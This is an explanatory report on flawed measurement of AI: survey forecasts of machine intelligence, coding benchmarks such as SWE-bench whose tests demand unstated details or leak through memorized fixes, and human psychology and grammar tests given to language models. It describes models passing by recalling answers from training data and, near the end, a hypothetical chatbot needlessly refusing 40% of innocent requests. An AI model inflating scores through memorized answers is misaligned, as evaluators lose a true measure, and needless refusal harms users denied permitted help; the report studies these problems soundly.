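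The forecasts were decades apart in every published round:

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

To calculate these dates, the researchers asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability and fitted a curve to them. They then averaged all the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so the dates are not the answers of a typical respondent. The dates record what respondents expected at the time of each survey, the latest of which took place less than a year after the launch of GPT-4, and they shouldn't be read as current forecasts.

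The order of the dates is as odd as the distance between them. If doing a job is itself a task, or a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every job. Full automation of labor must then be possible at least as early as high-level machine intelligence, and at any date it must be at least as probable:

P(every task by 2047) ≤ P(every occupation by 2047)

The researchers' average answers break this rule, much as people's answers about Linda break the conjunction rule. No individual was necessarily inconsistent, since each saw only one of the questions. But random assignment should have made the two groups similar, so something about the questions must have produced the gap.

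### Explaining a gap of 69 years

Some respondents may have read *full automation of labor* as a question about when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. The term sounds like something that happens to the economy, and the questionnaire from the previous round (AI Impacts, 2022) asked how likely it was that this "will happen" within a given number of years. Respondents might also have taken "task" to mean only mental work, and "occupation" to include physical work. Grace and her colleagues mention both possibilities, based on their experience testing the questions, but they don't say how often test respondents made either mistake.

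Another of their results counts against the idea that physical work explains the gap. Before estimating the date of full automation, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. If respondents had mainly doubted robots' dexterity, one would expect many of them to have named plumbers and electricians.

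*High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an essay by a former employee of AI Impacts, suggests a different reading of "task". Respondents may think of a task as something narrow and well specified, but many jobs also include broad, vague responsibilities. A manager, for example, has to notice problems that nobody has described. The two questions would then be about different things, which fits the answers about the last jobs to be automated. The writer's best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a task to be.

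Besides the difference in definitions, only the question about machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Researchers who expected a war or a collapse could therefore give a later date for full automation. According to the essay, most respondents probably did not read the wording closely enough for this to matter. A disruption would also have to be very likely to delay the average forecast by 69 years.

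The best evidence that many researchers had no settled view is that forecasts differed with how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The meaning of "task" can't explain that difference, because both groups had the same definition.

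People without a firm forecast would also be easily influenced by earlier questions. Those in the full-automation group first estimated when four occupations would be automated (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher), then did the same for a job they had named as one of the last to be automated. They could hardly then give an earlier date for all jobs together. According to the essay, people in the other group had often been thinking, just before their question, about a few specific tasks, such as folding laundry, which respondents expected machines to manage much sooner than surgery or AI research. Each group may have taken its examples as typical of what "every" covered.

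Part of the gap comes from the curves. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. Respondents who got fixed periods gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, so any later date in their curves is extrapolated. The method also assumes that full automation will happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe.

Wording doesn't always change these researchers' answers so much. Three versions of a question about whether AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad gave medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. The researchers may hold firmer views on the risk than on when human-level AI will arrive, or 5% may be a convenient answer for anyone who thinks a disaster unlikely but possible. One version asked only about the next 100 years, and its median was the same as without a limit.

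In the 2025 journal version of their article, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still say that they do not know what causes the gap. On balance, the evidence suggests that unsettled views explain much of it, since the predicted wait doubled under a single definition. But that effect was 17 years, which can't account for the whole 69-year gap. Different ideas of a "task" probably explain some of the rest, though the available data don't show how much.

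The essay proposes two further checks. The first is to give both questions to the same people. If the two dates then moved close together, the original gap would look like an effect of wording, while people who kept them far apart could explain how they thought the questions differed. The second is to compare respondents who had considered easy tasks with those who had considered hard ones, to see whether the examples influenced the date for "every task".

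Until someone does this, merging the answers is risky. The essay mentions a combined analysis that gives a single date, 2073. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the choices behind such an analysis. Combining the two groups makes sense if both answered about the same event and the wording only pushed their answers in opposite directions, but if they understood the questions to be about different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

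AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had still not published them on its blog in May 2026.

A newer expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also had a wording problem. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), the experts estimated what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, and the institute reported the averages as the chances of those scenarios. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect 30% of colleagues to say otherwise, so the estimated share can differ widely from the probability the expert would give. The experts may have understood the question, but readers were at risk of misunderstanding the results. The institute later corrected the wording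 of its report.

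## Coding tests that mark AI systems on unstated requirements

SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The test-takers are language models, AI systems trained to predict text, working as agents that can read and edit files and run programs on their own.

Each of the 2,294 tasks comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. The model gets a real bug report or request, along with the project's code from before anyone dealt with it, and writes a fix. The fix must then pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set failed on the old code and passed once the project's developers had fixed it, so it checks that the problem is gone. The second set passed both before and after the developers' fix, so it checks that the model hasn't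 broken anything else.

The developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that their own fix worked, and they had no reason to allow for other solutions. As a result, some tasks are underspecified, meaning the tests require something the report leaves out.

### Reviewing the tasks by hand

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting. To pass, a model had to make the function issue a warning that the setting was unused, in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing the fix. The model could not read that discussion.

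OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

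These percentages probably overstate the problem, because one strict reviewer could eliminate a task. But the best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had more easy tasks, which explains part of the increase. Scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed tasks that nobody could pass.

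Some tasks with unstated requirements remained in SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description never stated. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

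The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362.

One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention this name, but the tests start by importing the function. A model that put the same code in a function called `read_type_hint` would produce correct diagrams and still fail, because the tests would crash before checking them.

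Another task involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library sympy that looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developers fixed this and two other problems, and one of their changes made the function work when *p* is not prime. The task description mentions only the missing zero, although the tests cover all three fixes. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported problem and then failed the tests for the others.

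### Knowing the hidden name

A model may also pass an unfair test because its training data included the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. Companies train models on large amounts of public code, which can include versions of the SWE-bench projects that already contain the fix.

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, but the task description does not state this requirement explicitly. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added a parameter of this name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

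Passing this way is evidence of familiarity with Django's vocabulary, but little evidence of skill. Suppose two AI systems can each fix 80% of bugs, and the tests for a set of tasks all require a hidden name. The first system produces the name by guessing 10% of the time, and the second reproduces it from memory 50% of the time. The first will pass 8% of the tasks and the second 40%. In the model from the first section, both systems have the same *a*, *g* is 0, and only *u* differs. Army recruits who had seen advertisements for Crisco had a similar advantage over recent immigrants.

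To find out how common this memorization was, OpenAI used another model, GPT-5, to question three models from different companies about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could give the new line of code and its position in the file from just a task's identification number.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised code to measure how much being able to recite a fix raises a model's score. They renamed files and functions throughout each project, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the descriptions and rearranged and rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did. The scores of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused the largest drop of any single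 change.

To check whether unfamiliar names simply make code harder to understand, Chen and colleagues disguised newer tasks that dated from after the models' release. The models took more steps but solved about as many tasks as before. This suggests that the drop on the older tasks came mainly from losing familiar names and patterns.

Memorized fixes may matter less for newer models. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed tasks whose fixes had probably been in a model's training data. This lowered the ten best submissions' success rate on medium-difficulty tasks by more than a fifth. The reduction was 40% for models from 2023 and only 5% for those from 2025. But some newer models still reproduce a lot of code. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), which had models build 186 programs from scratch, three Anthropic models produced code that largely matched the original on 24 to 30 of them,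 while eight other models never did. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excludes the flagged ones from its headline scores.

### The successor had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are longer, and the model gets a list of requirements along with each task description. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

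In July, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the public tasks as broken, and engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had picked out, so they could not find flaws in the others.

Overly strict tests and missing requirements were again common. But in 9.4% of tasks, the engineers saw the main flaw as tests that checked too little of the requested change, so an incomplete fix could pass. Such flaws help explain how a model could score 80.3% when 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so the best model must have passed about a third of them or more, through lenient tests, good guesses or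 memory.

Rewriting the descriptions can show how many failures came from the missing information. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. In 141 of these, the main problem was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions did not state. Where they could, engineers added the missing requirement to the instructions and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to pass the tests by following the new instructions.

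One of the repaired tasks involved listing the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, models used its folder's name and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No model had solved the task before, but all five that Dan and colleagues tried solved it once the instructions said to remove ".app". They looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which no model had solved under the old wording. All the leading models now solve 15.

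The best score on the revised benchmark is 99.4%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Clearer instructions don't account for the whole improvement on the old 80.3%, because models have improved, and the revision also removed 89 tasks and repaired faults in the grading software. Even so, very few failures remain that could reflect a lack of skill.

### The same task with information removed

While these audits looked for existing flaws, Huang, Li and colleagues introduced flaws on purpose in *AM-BENCH* (October 2026). They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or summarizing an access log, from two other benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and each of the others removed one kind of information or made it ambiguous: the goal, the context needed to reach it (such as which data source to use), or the constraints on what the agent may do.

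For example, in one complete task, the AI system was told to report the number of lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, it was told to provide a suitable summary, and in the incomplete version, it was told which file to use but not what to produce. Every version used the same scoring.

Huang and colleagues tested five models, each with four harnesses (the programs that give a model its instructions and tools). They ran each combination three times on every task version, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the task description was complete, 76.5% of runs succeeded. The table shows the success rates for the other versions.

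| Information affected | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The same models attempted every version, so a lack of skill cannot explain these drops. They are far larger than the effects of simpler wording on English learners' scores. But Huang and colleagues removed information that they knew the agent needed, whereas a pupil may still understand a mathematics problem that contains a long word. The drops are evidence of how much an underspecified task can lower scores, but they don't indicate how common such tasks are in other benchmarks.

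The last row shows zero because an agent succeeded only if it both finished the task and obeyed the constraints. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as usual, but they obeyed the constraints in only 4.7% of runs and finished the task in none of those runs. With complete instructions, they obeyed the constraints 98.7% of the time.

Removing information also changed how the models ranked. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success rates on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth out of five on average across the versions with information removed. A company choosing a model by its score on underspecified tasks could therefore pick a different one than it would using complete tasks.

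Agents could ask for clarification, but nobody replied, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed. To estimate the effect of a reply, Huang and colleagues gave each run that asked a question the same system's average result on the complete task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were. An agent can notice it doesn't know what to produce, but has less reason to suspect a rule that nobody mentioned, much as survey respondents did not suspect that "furniture" excluded lamps. The estimate assumes every reply would have supplied all the missing information.

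### Using AI to check the tests

Reviewing tasks by hand is slow. Repairing SWE-bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours. Researchers have therefore begun using language models to look for flawed tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two models each task's description and tests, and asked them whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write from the description would pass. The method flagged a task as flawed only if both answers were no. Among tasks that earlier reviews had classified, it flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

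The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the method was just flagging hard tasks, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests where they required details that the task descriptions left open. They then ran the new tests on 2,186 fixes that had failed the old ones, and 61% passed.

Looser tests pass more fixes even if nothing was wrong with the originals. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed fixes passed. In most of the cases they inspected, these fixes had missed something the original test was right to check. Some of the 61% probably had the same problem. If all of them were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, so strict tests lower any submission's score by at most 60 tasks (12 percentage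 points).

Other auditing tools look for a wider range of faults, including wrong answer keys and missing software. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7%. The share was 14.1% for coding and 42.2% for tests of AI safety. The tool flagged the pylint and sympy tasks without access to OpenAI's audit. It also found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of another benchmark had fixed independently.

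Experts reviewed 56 of the major problems it had reported, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. Roughly a quarter of such reports are therefore wrong in some respect, so deleting every flagged task would remove some fair ones. If those tasks are hard, removing them will raise scores by making the test easier rather than fairer.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of these flaws to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. People who have solved a problem tend to think their own choices are obvious. In one chemistry task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule's structure in letters and symbols. The scoring program looked for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet", so it would reject a list that followed the instructions. Several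 rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

Tu and colleagues' tool can check 50 tasks for less than $15, and in one set it found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified. They still want experts to judge its findings, because a problem that isn't on the experts' list may be a false alarm or a real flaw that everyone had missed.

Writing new tasks doesn't prevent the problem. *TestJack* (2026) examined 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose creators wrote the instructions from scratch and reviewed them, and classified 29 as underspecified. Scoring that is too lenient may be more common than scoring that is too strict, as *Veritas* (2026) found when it examined six benchmarks. In 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the official checks gave full marks to an incomplete version of the reference solution. An auditor who looks only for unfair failures would miss these errors, which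 raise scores.

### Is guessing part of the job?

Real bug reports are often vague, and programmers have to work out what the writer wants. A benchmark that spells out every requirement could therefore miss an important skill. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the announcement of its own benchmark, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, argues that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, and that most coding benchmarks fail to measure this. The best model scored 45.5% on Cognition's benchmark, compared with 99.4% on the revised SWE-bench Pro. However, Cognition's tasks also involve large changes to large projects, so the gap doesn't measure how poorly models infer unstated requirements.

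The argument holds when the code contains enough evidence to show what is required. If every other function in a project reports invalid dates the same way, a good programmer will make the new one do so too, and a test can fairly check it. For this reason, OpenAI let the agents in its second audit search each project's code before deciding that a requirement was missing. Aggarwal and Hu's judges could not search the code. They wrongly flagged four tasks whose descriptions each left a detail open, such as the exact text of an error message, yet nearly all the best submissions passed those tasks. The models may have followed a convention in the code, or remembered the original fix.

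Nothing in the pylint report, though, points to the name `get_annotation` over any other sensible name. A human programmer who chose a different one wouldn't be penalized, because a colleague could ask for a new name before accepting the fix. In SWE-bench, the model can't ask anyone which name to use or change it afterwards.

Part of a programmer's job is to ask about unclear requirements. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a way to train models to ask better questions about underspecified software tasks. A benchmark for this skill needs someone to answer the questions, and its scoring has to give credit for useful ones. Otherwise, it rewards models that guess confidently over models that notice a missing requirement.

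Benchmark makers could also tell readers what the tests assume. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published ranking should come with a list of the hidden requirements, the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. A company that gives an agent carefully specified work could then rely on the second score, while one whose staff write two-line bug reports would need to test how well the agent infers the missing details.

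## Human reasoning and grammar tests given to language models

Coding agents sometimes fail because a task leaves out something the tests require. A similar problem arises when researchers give language models tests that psychologists and linguists designed for people. People usually get instructions and some practice first. Early language models had mainly learned to continue a text, so a wrong answer could mean that the model lacked the ability or that the prompt hadn't made the task clear.

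Most of the models in these experiments came out in 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems. Leading models now reason in writing before answering and can run their own code, which removes two of the obstacles that lowered the early scores.

### Verbs in nested clauses

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "are" goes with "keys" and "holds" goes with "man". A reader has to keep track of both subjects at once. Many linguists see the ability to put one clause inside another as central to human language.

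In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested 61 Italian students and an older type of language model on such sentences. The model did worse than chance on the inner verb ("holds" in the English example), giving the wrong form a higher probability more than half the time. The students did slightly better than chance.

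*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 in English. The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms. GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb in sentences without a phrase like "near the cabinet". With such a phrase, all four sizes did worse than chance when the inner subject was singular and the other nouns were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds".

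The students had much more help than the models. The testers told them to look for mistakes and gave them 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions. After each of the 540 test sentences, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). GPT-2 had no instructions, examples or feedback.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen made the comparison fairer in 2023. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a 2022 model, several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than the students, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that the students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after the practice.

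Chinchilla was newer and larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement. But GPT-3, also much larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance on the same hard sentences when given no examples, so size alone was probably not enough.

A few example sentences can't teach Chinchilla English grammar, but they may also have taught it that the first verb should match the second noun. The students could have learned the same rule from 540 rounds of feedback. The retest therefore doesn't show how well the model or the students would do without preparation, but it removes the evidence that people are better at these sentences.

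### Asking which sentence is better

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Testers can therefore compare sentences without asking the model anything. For example, they can check whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" gets a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

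The other way is to show the model both sentences and ask which is more grammatically correct, with "1" or "2" as the answer. To answer well, the model also has to interpret the question and match each number to a sentence. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, treat this extra work as an auxiliary task demand. They compared the two methods on 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

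Comparing probabilities generally gave better results than asking the models, and the difference was usually larger for small models. In two model families, however, the difference hardly changed with size. When asked, the models in those families, which had at most 12 billion parameters, scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Hu and Frank measured the difference in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Suppose a small model scores 90% by probabilities and 60% when asked, while a large one scores 95% and 85%:

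small model: ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 1.79

large model: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.21

In this invented case, asking the question costs the small model more. Hu and Frank made similar comparisons in three other areas:

| Ability | Easier method | Harder method | Did the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Compare probabilities | Ask which sentence is better | Yes (p = 0.046) |
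| Predicting a word | Read off its probability | Ask which word comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Completing digit patterns | Choose an answer | Write an answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick questions | Choose an answer | Write an answer | Not significantly |

The *p* value is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong if size made no difference. It is 0.046 for grammar, so the evidence on grammar is fairly weak.

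Guessing is also a problem in the last two rows. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, and the right one is $1.50. A model that chooses between these at random will be right half the time, but a model that writes down a random price will almost never be right. A gap in scores between the two methods can therefore appear even if the model has no relevant ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because random guessing scores 50% with either method.

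Linguists have disagreed about whether it is fairer to ask a language model for grammar judgments or to compare the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether individual sentences were grammatically correct, and found low accuracy and a tendency to say yes. Hu and colleagues then compared probabilities for the same material and found nearly perfect results on most types of sentence. The exception was nested clauses, where people also performed near chance.

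Dentella and her colleagues object that nobody can measure such probabilities in people, and that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, regardless of which sentence it is compared with. Millière replies that the comparison still gives useful evidence about which grammatical features affect a model. Both points seem right. Probabilities are better evidence of whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but a company that wants a model to correct essays needs to know whether it can give the right answer when asked.

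### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 American undergraduates on most types of these puzzles.

GPT-3 might have relied on similar sequences in its training data. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) tested this with puzzles in a reordered alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) did the same with many alphabets, including some made of symbols, and showed the alphabet with each puzzle. In one alphabet, *b* and *u* had swapped places, so *b* followed *t*. If *c d e f* becomes *c d e g* in that alphabet, *q r s t* becomes *q r s b*.

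The table shows the average scores across the ordinary and altered alphabets. In some puzzles, the question also differed from the example, such as by doubling every letter or replacing letters with numbers.

| Added changes | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
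| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3's score in the second row is not quite comparable with the others because it leaves out the symbol alphabets. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet changed. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did badly with every alphabet. The model in the first section similarly predicts that misread words have less effect on scores that are already low.

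Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' reasoning was less robust than people's. They had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so the models seem to have understood what "next" meant.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the puzzles also require counting. To see how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find their positions in a list, and language models were poor at this at the time. They gave GPT-4 puzzles in a shuffled alphabet and let it write and run code, without telling it to use code for counting. GPT-4 solved 70 of 120, about as well as people did.

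This supports their explanation, but they changed more than one thing. In the version without code, they told GPT-4 to give only the answer. In the version with code, it could also reason step by step in writing, which often helps by itself. Better evidence comes from ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter. GPT-4 used code to find the size of the skip in only one of them, and that was the only one it got right.

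The ability to name the next letter doesn't rule out their explanation either. If a model names it correctly 95% of the time and a puzzle requires this four times, the model will avoid mistakes in only about 81% of puzzles (0.95⁴). Some of Webb and colleagues' puzzles also required skipping letters, which the simple check didn't cover.

Some of GPT-4's answers were marked wrong only because they followed a different rule from the tester's. In one puzzle, *x k l y w* became *x y l k w*. The tester's rule was to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*, but the scoring accepts only the sorted answer.

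Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule. Accepting those answers would raise its score from 58% to 78%. People's scores would rise too, since 39% of human errors in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell also followed such a rule. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that these puzzles have no single correct answer and that Webb and his colleagues used their own intuitions to decide which answers to accept.

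### Which demands are auxiliary?

Making a test harder is different from adding an auxiliary demand. In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, larger numbers usually make a test harder, but turning a sum into a word problem changes what else the test requires.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, propose that an auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The question about two sentences meets both conditions, because a system could be sensitive to grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

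The alphabet puzzles are harder to classify. Counting isn't part of analogy in general, but noticing that one letter follows another is part of solving these puzzles. People also have to keep track of positions, although this may be easier for them because they can look back at the alphabet. Whether counting is auxiliary therefore depends on the claim being tested. It is reasonable to help GPT-4 count if the claim is that it can apply a relation to new material, but its difficulty with counting is part of the result if the claim is that it can solve unfamiliar puzzles unaided.

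Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers ask whether a model used a shortcut when it succeeds, but too readily conclude that it lacks the competence when it fails. They suspect that this unequal treatment comes from a reasonable wish not to credit models with human abilities they don't have.

A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before answering. In one example, someone putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something was "too big", and the model has to fill in what that was. A model allowed only a few internal steps favoured "jars", but with more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 can do more computation because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test such models, so their results can't show whether these models have the same weakness.

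The opposite danger is that someone can always suggest another hidden demand. Lewis and Mitchell also gave models grids of digits with one digit missing. GPT-4 scored 81.0% when the gap was in the usual place, at the bottom right, but only 47.7% when it could be anywhere. People did slightly better when the gap could be anywhere. Counting through an alphabet cannot explain GPT-4's drop, and GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid.

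Filling a gap in the middle may be awkward for a system trained to continue text from the end. But defending the system this way adds a new explanation for a new failure, like supposing that a pupil gave a private meaning to the words in each of fifteen wrong answers. To support the explanation, researchers would have to remove the suspected obstacle, leave the rest of the problem unchanged and see whether the score rises. Lampinen's retest and the experiment with code come close to this, though each also changed something else.

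Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. On 18 problems that involved choosing the story most analogous to another, GPT-4 was right 16 times when the correct story came first and 11 times when it came second. A tester who always put the correct story first would have overestimated GPT-4's ability.

### Following the rules of an invented language

If a model answers a question about English correctly, it may have understood the question or just followed a familiar pattern. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using descriptions of made-up languages. The rules often went against common patterns in ordinary text, and the descriptions included no examples of correct output, so a model could succeed only by using the description.

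Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which reasoned in writing first. Each produced 50 answers per rule. At least one model clearly followed every rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can use the meaning of an instruction, but don't claim that this amounts to human understanding.

The tasks were still hard, and the models' performance varied greatly. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that one difficulty may be controlling whether the instruction or the familiar pattern determines the output. If so, a model can fail even though it has the relevant knowledge. Similarly, the children in Hawkins and colleagues' study reasoned well about imaginary bangas but fell back on what they knew about real birds.

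Zimmerman and colleagues also warn that a model can do well on a benchmark that doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. In most benchmarks, the familiar answer and the answer that follows from the instructions are the same, so a right answer gives little information about how the model reached it. The researchers chose some models for being open or simple rather than for being the strongest, so the results can't be used to rank current systems.

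### When the tester's own term is unclear

A score can be misleading even when the model understood every question, because readers may understand the name of the measured ability differently from the test's creators. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522).

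"Harmlessness" was one of the contested terms. Suppose a tester gives two AI systems 100 dangerous requests and 100 innocent ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The first system refuses 98 dangerous requests and 40 innocent ones. The second refuses 90 dangerous requests and 2 innocent ones.

| Definition of harmlessness | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 98% | 90% |
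| Refusing dangerous requests and answering innocent ones | 79% | 94% |

Both systems may have understood all 200 requests. A hospital that wants a chatbot to answer questions about overdoses might choose the first system because of its 98% score, without realizing that it doesn't account for needless refusals.

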